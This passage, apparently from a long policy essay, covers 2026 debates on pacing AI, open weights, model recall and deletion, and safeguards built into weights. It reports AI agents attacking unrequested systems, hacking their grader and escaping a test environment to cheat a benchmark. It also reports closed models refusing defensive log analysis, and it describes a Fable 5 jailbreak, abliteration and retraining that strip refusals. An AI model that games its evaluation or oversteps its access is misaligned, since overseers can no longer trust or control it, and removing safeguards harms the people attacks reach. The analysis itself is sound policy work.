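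Most of the calls in 2026 have been for pace limits, or for the means to impose them. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors. The July petition *Pacing the Frontier* sought government support for an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. People can support developing these tools without agreeing on when to use them.

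Amodei's September essay went further. In January he had called substantially slowing AI untenable. What changed his mind, he wrote, was the acceleration over the summer and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

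1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the commercial race. Karpf agrees that such a race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive made the proposal.

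The White House still chose to let AI companies police themselves. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

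At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because he believes careful companies can build it safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

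The speed limit, the most concrete part, would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days as its own policy. If a company finishes a new model every six months, a 14-day wait takes up about 8% of the cycle, and a wait of 60 to 90 days takes up between a third and a half. Progress would slow by less than that if researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. So the rule might prevent a runaway acceleration, but it would not come close to halting progress.

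Congress has several bills before it, and none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much else they would do:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
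- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Only the SAFE AI Act limits the pace of development in the strict sense. Requiring approval before release mainly controls who gets a model, and the developer could still use an unreleased model to build the next one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show listed warning signs, and it would pause advanced development. Parekh notes that Democrats will take control of both houses in January.

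### What the extra time would be for

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has raised a common objection to a pause by asking, "pause to do what?" A delay postpones new medicines and other benefits. If researchers don't know how to use the time, the world reaches the same danger later and no better prepared.

Amodei agrees that this was a good objection in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and try to fix. In his view, an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* adds that the time could also be used to improve security around biology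 laboratories, which doesn't depend on understanding AI.

Scher and colleagues want time to solve alignment, but also to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They write that five years might reduce the risk a good deal but might not be enough. They also doubt that AI systems could do the alignment research quickly during a short pause, because early systems may not be good enough at it and more capable ones may not be safe to use.

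Both answers favour slowing down, but they conflict on timing. Amodei's best reason for slowing now is that the models have become dangerous enough to learn from, whereas Barnett's best reason for early restraint is that nobody can verifiably get rid of a dangerous model once it exists. Waiting for more informative models therefore uses up the safety margin that the treaty is meant to protect. Advocates of an early halt have to show that researchers could make progress with the models they already have. This is easier to believe in 2026 than it was in 2023, but Amodei's answer doesn't establish that a halt of several decades would be useful.

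### What enforcement would cost in liberty

A halt would require governments to have powers that many people don't want them to have. Under the draft treaty, officials could interview researchers about their work, track where they are employed and place auditors inside their organisations. Scher's catalogue adds monitoring software on work computers, offices that ban personal phones, lie detectors and sting operations. The draft would ban publishing or teaching prohibited research as well as doing it. Everything the technical body learned would go unfiltered to the American and Chinese governments, which ought to worry a researcher who distrusts either of them.

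Scher and colleagues reply that chip inspections are mild compared with the alternative. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between 1 and 10 people could control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they propose narrow legal powers, multinational control and transparency.

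This reply should persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who thinks it is far off would be weighing a definite loss of freedom against a speculative one. The precedents are also less reassuring than they seem. American nuclear secrecy law covers even ideas that private citizens come up with themselves, and it is still unsettled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided it. Another precedent is the arms-export rules that the United States used until 1996 to hold back private development and use of encryption, which people now rely on to protect themselves.

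Scher accepts that officials could misuse the verification tools to repress political opponents, suppress legitimate research or spy more widely than the treaty allows. The risk varies a lot from tool to tool. Protecting whistleblowers threatens almost nobody, and automated code checks could be done without people seeing most of the material. Monitoring large data centres mostly affects companies that already keep detailed records of what their machines do.

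Limits on research are harder to defend on these grounds, but dropping them wouldn't necessarily leave people freer. Without them, training would get cheaper, and the regime would eventually fail unless governments monitored home computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. Their treaty would place tens of thousands of specialists under close watch so that governments never have a reason to inspect everyone else's computers.

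## The case for open release and stronger defences

Many people would refuse that bargain because they expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do. They would rather fund defences than surveillance of researchers. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to take a similar view of hacking. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads their June call to action as an admission that nobody can still keep AI's offensive skills in benign hands.

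People who want to concentrate on defence disagree about whether the spread of powerful models is good. Some want developers to publish such models because they distrust whoever would otherwise control them. Others would welcome a delay but don't think it can last.

### Preparing for a capability that will spread

The policy researcher Helen Toner belongs to the second group. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI may soon help people hack infrastructure or make bioweapons, and that some of them will try. But she objects to the usual remedy of keeping such models out of their hands indefinitely.

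A policy can target frontier AI, which only a few companies can afford to develop, or a fixed capability that keeps getting cheaper, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. Toner compares containing a fixed capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where each weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

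Toner also criticises advocates of open models who stop at this point, because showing that a ban would fail doesn't prevent the attacks. She wants governments to make the most of the adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability becomes widely available. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, add new AI tools to widely used security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because defenders can start work sooner.

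So Toner supports some nonproliferation, as long as it is narrow and temporary. The forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI* proposes a formal version to apply if open models catch up with closed ones. Developers would have to let people build a new model into their defences before publishing its weights, much as security researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

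Toner doesn't promise that this will work. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She limits the argument to misuse by people, because society has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself.

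Bernardi and colleagues divide the defensive work into avoidance, which makes a harmful use harder or riskier; defence, which stops the use from succeeding; and remedy, which limits the damage if it does succeed. Against fake videos made to swing an election, criminalising election interference is avoidance, labelling where videos come from is defence, and rerunning the election in an extreme case is remedy. Society would have to keep assessing risks, choosing responses and measuring whether they worked. This can be slow, and Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. They present such adaptation as a complement to controls on models and recommend releasing models in stages to give society more time.

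### Defences away from the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less faith in controls on models. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model usually lacks the context needed to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords). They would therefore put the main defences in the systems that attacks reach, such as email filters, web browsers and operating systems. They would defend against bioweapons by restricting dangerous materials and equipment.

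Their general aim is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They sort policies for it into four groups:

1. Protect the foundations of democracy, such as the free press.
2. Build up expertise, in government and elsewhere.
3. Develop direct defences and early-warning systems.
4. Make AI widely available, including through open models.

They think the first three would help whatever AI turns into, but concede that the fourth, open release, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Open release therefore depends more than the rest of their programme on their forecast of fairly gradual progress. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects that forecast and predicts that AI will begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become so capable that assumptions about what it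 can't do no longer hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation creates dangers. If many products rely on the same model, one flaw in it affects them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping models secret would also be badly exposed if one leaked. The first argument is weaker, because many products could also rely on the same open model.

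*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) estimates that nonproliferation gains a few months at most. It argues that governments have neglected resilience, despite its usefulness, because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is a problem for the paper's position, because a government that can't organise resilience may face the new capabilities without it. The paper responds that ordinary policymaking is worth repairing anyway, since AI won't be the last technology to need it.

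### Buterin's distrust of central control

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, wants to speed up defensive technology in particular. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means favouring technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and that don't give more power to a central authority. The four areas he has in mind are physical, biological, computer and information defence.

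He illustrates the biological part with an imagined pandemic in 2042. People have filtered air indoors and pocket testers that can detect the new virus after a software update. About 60% of them wear a mask when the tester finds the virus nearby and stay at home when they test positive. Together with the filters, this means each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak ends within two months.

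Buterin distrusts central control because he thinks the centre often causes the danger. He cites the Covid pandemic, which he says government-funded research may have started. He also notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He considers militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and AI safety laws normally exempt them. But he rejects decentralisation without defence, because where attacking is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes power permanently.

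The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that most of these defences won't be ready if superintelligence is only about six years away. He responded by supporting two kinds of restraint. The first is legal liability, which might extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, so that everybody has a reason to secure their computers. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week, and the signatures would cover all the chips or none, so no country could exempt its own military.

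This is much like the chip controls in Scher and colleagues' treaty, but it would be temporary and would exempt consumer hardware. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps because he expects anything that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

### The open-weights letter

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model and promised to publish the weights. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the gap between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Reports soon followed that some American officials wanted to ban US companies from using Chinese open models.

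Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against such restrictions, on July 24. Google and OpenAI joined within days, though both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Microsoft's copy of the letter had more than 270 signers by August 3, but Anthropic did not sign.

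The letter argues that published weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. The signers admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

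The argument about scrutiny relies on an imperfect comparison with open-source software. Users of an open-source program install fixes for bugs that people find, but an attacker has no reason to install a fix for an open-weight model. Scrutiny therefore does more to improve the next model than the current one. The argument about concentration is stronger because it doesn't depend on how attackers and defenders fare. A business with its own copy of a model can't lose access overnight the way Anthropic's customers did in June.

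A security breach earlier in July gave the signers a useful example. Models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, to try to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reports that closed models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines. This shows that defenders need models that will work for them in an emergency, but those models don't have to be open. The owner of a closed model could approve certain defenders in advance, as Anthropic does with its flaw-finding model.

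Axios also points out that a company's position tends to match its business interests. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while cheap open models could reduce the profits of companies that sell access to closed ones. OpenAI is a partial exception. It signed the letter shortly after its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says this claim deserves scrutiny. If Ball is right, people who want AI to progress more slowly have a reason to welcome open weights.

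### Anthropic's reply

On July 27 Amodei answered for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and it could do that in secret without publishing anything. His second was that criminals or terrorists would misuse a model, and a ban on its use by American businesses wouldn't stop them. He proposed three other measures:

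1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier.
3. Require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

The letter also calls for the law to deal with unlawful copying, but it defends distillation in general as a normal technique. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) called this the letter's one surprising point.

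Mandatory testing could divide the two sides more than Amodei suggests. If the government may block a model that fails, the requirement works as a ban on that model. A closed model that fails might still be safe to sell with filters and monitoring, which are much harder to apply to an open one. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any open model. A licensing law might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any such law either way.

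### Waiting for the first disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander is neutral about open weights and doubts that they can last. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he argued that people worried about AI still shouldn't use their political influence to push for an early ban. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after one happens. His examples are the September 11 attacks, Covid and the Hugging Face breach. It follows that early action is worth the political influence it takes only when waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late.

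Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets this condition, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking doesn't, because governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism is scarier, but he notes that the median attack in Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents killed nobody. AI will presumably make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and he expects governments to ban everything after the first few deaths. Open weights also have many supporters who are convinced they are right. Besides the letter's signers, Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that nearly 200 startups sent President Trump their own letter.

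All this depends on a small disaster coming before a large one. Alexander gives the best counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in between. A rough calculation shows how much the speed matters. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attacks happen at random, *r* times a year on average, and the nine doublings take *T* years, the chance of no attack in that period is e^(−*rT*). The inputs below are invented.

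| Time per doubling | Attacks per year | Length of the period | Chance of no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 4.5 years | 11% |
| 2 months | 0.5 | 1.5 years | 47% |
| 2 months | 2 | 1.5 years | 5% |

The last row matches Alexander's reply that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. But an attack is only a warning if people find out that AI was involved. If investigators recognised one case in four, the 5% would go back up to 47%. The warning also has to come early enough for governments to respond before someone publishes the more dangerous model. If a response took a year, only attacks in the first six months would help, and even with two recognised attacks a year, the chance of no timely warning would be 37%. The calculation also assumes that attacks become more effective gradually, but some capabilities appear abruptly.

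Alexander's premise is much more likely to hold for hacking. Attacks on computers happen every day and vary enormously in size, so some damaging but survivable ones should come before any catastrophic one.

Whether governments would then act is less certain than he suggests. September 11 killed almost 3,000 people and Covid killed millions, so neither shows how governments respond to a small disaster. The response to the small Hugging Face breach was mild. In early August the White House was planning a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt lower-cost open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A month later, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. This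 is weak evidence, because the models behind the breach were closed and did little damage.

The programmer antirez expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier company while it is testing a new model. The first disaster may therefore not involve open weights, and a government that reacted to it might restrict the company and leave open models alone.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a single major misuse could turn the public against openness altogether, which gives supporters of open weights their own reason to act early. It recommends stronger safeguards, a more resilient society and clear standards for open release before such a misuse occurs.

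### What defenders would have to gain

For open release to make people safer, defenders must gain more than attackers from the same capability, or gain it earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of a tool that helps defenders more than attackers is the fuzzer, a program that finds software flaws by feeding other programs unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download one. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Amodei offers biology as a counterexample. He worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years.

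Getting a capability early helps defenders only if they can finish their work during the head start. If open models trail closed ones by 3–5 months, that may be enough time to fix a web browser but not to replace a hospital's computers, unless the hospital had started earlier because of a forecast.

Toner's plan needs only a sufficient head start for defenders, so it can work even where a capability favours attackers. The letter's signers need to prove more, because if a company publishes a frontier model's weights as soon as it finishes training, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, and defenders still have to come out ahead. The signers' case is easier to make while the best open models trail closed ones, because defenders can then prepare with a closed model first.

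## Whether a released model can be recalled

Both sides of the dispute over open weights accept that a developer loses control of a model by publishing it. Two releases in the summer of 2026, seven weeks apart, show how this affects whether a model can be recalled. Anthropic took one model offline on the day the US government demanded restrictions. The other was released as files that anyone could download, so no government could have taken it offline.

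### How Fable 5 went offline and came back

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026) cites reporting that Amazon's security team told the White House about the jailbreak.

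The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred foreign nationals from the two models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban included foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees.

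The legal tool was export control, which governments normally use to keep goods and technology from going abroad. American rules can also treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known American use of such powers against a particular frontier model. It warns clients that the rule could cover indirect use, such as when an office tool sends a foreign employee's requests to Fable 5 in the background.

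It's doubtful that the jailbreak justified all this. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If so, the order withheld almost nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but this comes from anonymous sources.

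On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The Next Web reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to hunt for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks suspicious ones. The classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to give designated officials early access to models that advance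 the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to test before broad release.

Users lost both models for almost three weeks, although they could still use Anthropic's other models. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had to replace it, and any replacement might need new checks before they could rely on it. When Fable 5 returned, it was also somewhat worse for programmers, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

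The shutdown could not undo what the models had already produced. InfoQ reported in June that Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. "Recalling" fairly describes what users experienced, but they had no copies of the model to return, because they had only used it through a connection that Anthropic could close.

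### Kimi K3 and the arithmetic of copying

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16 and published its weights on July 27. For the 11 days in between, K3 was a hosted model like Fable 5, and Moonshot could still have decided not to publish the weights. The Chinese government could presumably have ordered it not to. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out that American regulators had no such power over a Chinese company.

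They had some warning, because the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights came out. K3 was well behind the best American models, but in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

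The American government forced the withdrawal of a model whose safeguards had one narrow gap, but could not stop the release of K3, whose safeguards barely hindered hacking. K3 stayed available because the government had no company it could order to withdraw it, as it had with the first model. K3's lower capability counts in its favour, but it wasn't the reason K3 stayed available.

Moonshot's model card gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means weights, and says that it stores them in a four-bit format. A byte is eight bits, so the file should take up about

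2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

A one-gigabit connection carries 125 million bytes a second, so at full speed it would move 1.4 terabytes in about 3.1 hours. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists the actual download as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 3.5 hours. The download is larger partly because the four-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights.

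Copying can also happen in parallel. Suppose one person has the file, and everyone who has it passes it to one new person every 3.5 hours. The number of copies doubles each time, reaching more than 1,000 after 35 hours. In practice, copies can spread faster because thousands of people can download the file from the same public site at once.

Running K3 is much harder than storing it. A cheap hard drive can hold the file, but a computer needs well over a terabyte of fast memory to run the model at a useful speed, and the model card on Dell's site lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips. Many people will therefore use K3 through a hosting company. Willison found seven providers already offering it on the day of release. A government could order the providers within its borders to stop, which would cut off many casual users but have little effect on an organisation with its own copy and server.

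Moonshot kept some legal control through K3's licence. A business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. This requirement protects Moonshot's income more than safety, and it will mostly bind companies that have something to lose in court. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence expressly forbade it.

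### Why nobody can verify deletion

If Moonshot regretted the release and every government agreed to help recall the model, Moonshot could take down its download page and other sites could remove their copies. Officials would then have to find out who had downloaded the weights and whether any of those people had passed them on. They might be able to identify the downloaders from download logs, but the logs wouldn't record copies shared afterwards.

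Even one company would struggle to prove that it had deleted a model, as explained in the earlier discussion of a treaty. After a public release, everyone with a copy would have the same problem. People can prove that they have a file, for instance by answering questions about randomly chosen parts of it, but no similar test can prove that they don't. An inspector who searches a computer and finds nothing can't rule out a copy on a drive in another building.

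Finding a model is difficult even when the inspector has the drive. Investigators often look for known files by their checksum, a short number that a program computes from a file's contents. If the owner alters a single weight, the checksum changes but the model works just as well. If the owner encrypts the file, it looks like random data. Each retrained version contains most of what the original learned, so the law would have to define when a retrained version becomes a different model.

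A recall would also have to be almost perfect, because one surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. If each of 1,000 holders independently has a 99.9% chance of obeying an order to delete, the chance that all of them obey is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 holders, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. The general public's rate of obedience would be far below 99.9%.

Switching off Fable 5 was easy to verify by comparison, because anyone could send a request and see that it failed. But this test was enough only because the government had asked for an end to access. If it had ordered Anthropic to destroy the weights, it would have needed another way to check whether the company had done so.

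### What regulators have made companies delete

Regulators sometimes order companies to destroy models, and they rely largely on the companies' word that they have complied. In the best-known case, the Everalbum order described earlier, the final settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company to delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts on its photo app, Ever, and the models built from users' uploads.

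By then the company hardly needed the old models. It had closed the app in August 2020 and carried on as Paravision, by its own account a successful business selling face recognition for building security, payments, travel and government services. In September 2020, four months before the FTC announced the case, it released a new model. A Paravision representative told Biometric Update that this model didn't use any Ever users' data. Deleting the old models under the order couldn't remove what the company's engineers had learned from building them.

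According to the FTC, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without their parents' permission. A 2022 order required the companies to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. They had 90 days, and had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order may not have destroyed any models, since nobody had accused Kurbo of training or using algorithms with the data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

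The order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, also described earlier, required the company to direct third parties to delete the images and anything developed from them, according to the FTC. HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own photos and videos, and 60 days to identify the third parties that had received any and instruct them to delete theirs. This is feasible when a company has a list of its suppliers, but Moonshot has no list of everyone who holds Kimi K3.

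A more recent case shows how long a model can survive before anyone acts. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent company in March 2026. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing. Clarifai certified on April 7 that it had deleted the photos. On April 16 it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on them and hadn't shared the data, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). This was twelve years after Clarifai received the photos, so it had probably already got whatever use it would from the models.

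| Company | What had to go, or went | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Photos from closed accounts; models built from users' uploads | Selling face recognition with a newer model |
| WW and Kurbo | Children's data; any algorithms derived from it | Building models from lawfully collected data |
| Rite Aid | Images and algorithms derived from them, including third parties' copies | Using facial recognition again after five years |
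| Clarifai | About three million photos; models trained on them | Training new models on other photos |

These orders still have some value because they take away the benefit of breaking the law and give a company that expects to lose its model a reason to check where its data came from. They work best against a business with a known address, few copies of its model and a reputation to protect.

Courts may hesitate to order the deletion of a frontier model, which costs far more to replace than a small one and may have millions of users who did nothing wrong. Wilf-Townsend (2025) proposes a proportionality test for model deletion, in which a court would weigh the company's culpability, the hardships on each side and the alternative remedies. Under such a test, deletion would be much easier to justify for a small face-recognition model built on stolen photos than for a general-purpose model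 trained on a tiny share of unlawful data.

### Making weights safer before release

If nobody can recall the weights, the developer can only make them safe before publication. The classifier that helped bring back Fable 5 would not protect downloaded weights, because it is a separate program on Anthropic's servers, and anyone running the weights elsewhere can leave such a program out. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves.

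The usual protection of this kind is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that people with access to the weights can often undo this training easily. In the institute's tests on 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got around this without changing the weights, just by asking again a few times.

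People who remove a released model's safeguards often use a method called abliteration. They compare the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, find the pattern associated with refusing, and edit the weights to suppress it. Transformer reports that thousands of such "uncensored" models are available on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened when users retrained a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

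Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and teaches it not to use that knowledge. More ambitious methods try to make sure the knowledge isn't there, or that nobody can easily put it back:

- **Filtering training data.** The developer removes dangerous material, such as detailed work on making viruses more harmful, before training starts. The model never learns it, so there is nothing for an attacker to uncover.
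- **Unlearning.** The developer trains the model normally and then adjusts the weights to remove particular knowledge. This is cheaper than starting again, but it may only suppress the knowledge, in which case a little retraining can bring it back.
- **Tamper resistance.** During training, the developer imitates attackers who try to retrain the model, and adjusts the weights so that these attempts achieve as little as possible. An attacker may still succeed with a method the developer didn't imitate.
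- **Modular training.** The developer steers dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the network and cuts that part out of the public version. A hosted version for approved users could keep it. The difficulty is that knowledge may not stay in its assigned part.

Transformer summarises critics as saying that unlearning and tamper resistance either damage useful abilities or fail when people try to get around them, but argues that it is far too early to dismiss these methods.

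Even a method that works perfectly only makes a capability harder to obtain. Suppose filtering removed dangerous material that made up 0.1% of the training text for a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train (both numbers are invented). Training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so teaching the model the missing material would take about 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s could do that in about a week, if the model fits in their memory. The attacker must also find the material and know what to do with it, which would stop many people, but probably not a government. Someone might also skip the retraining and give the model the relevant documents along with the question.

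Filtering should therefore work best where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and hard to obtain, as it is for some biological weapons. It looks much less promising as a way to stop models from finding software flaws. A model that can write and repair code already has most of the knowledge needed to attack software, and removing that knowledge would ruin the model for its main customers.

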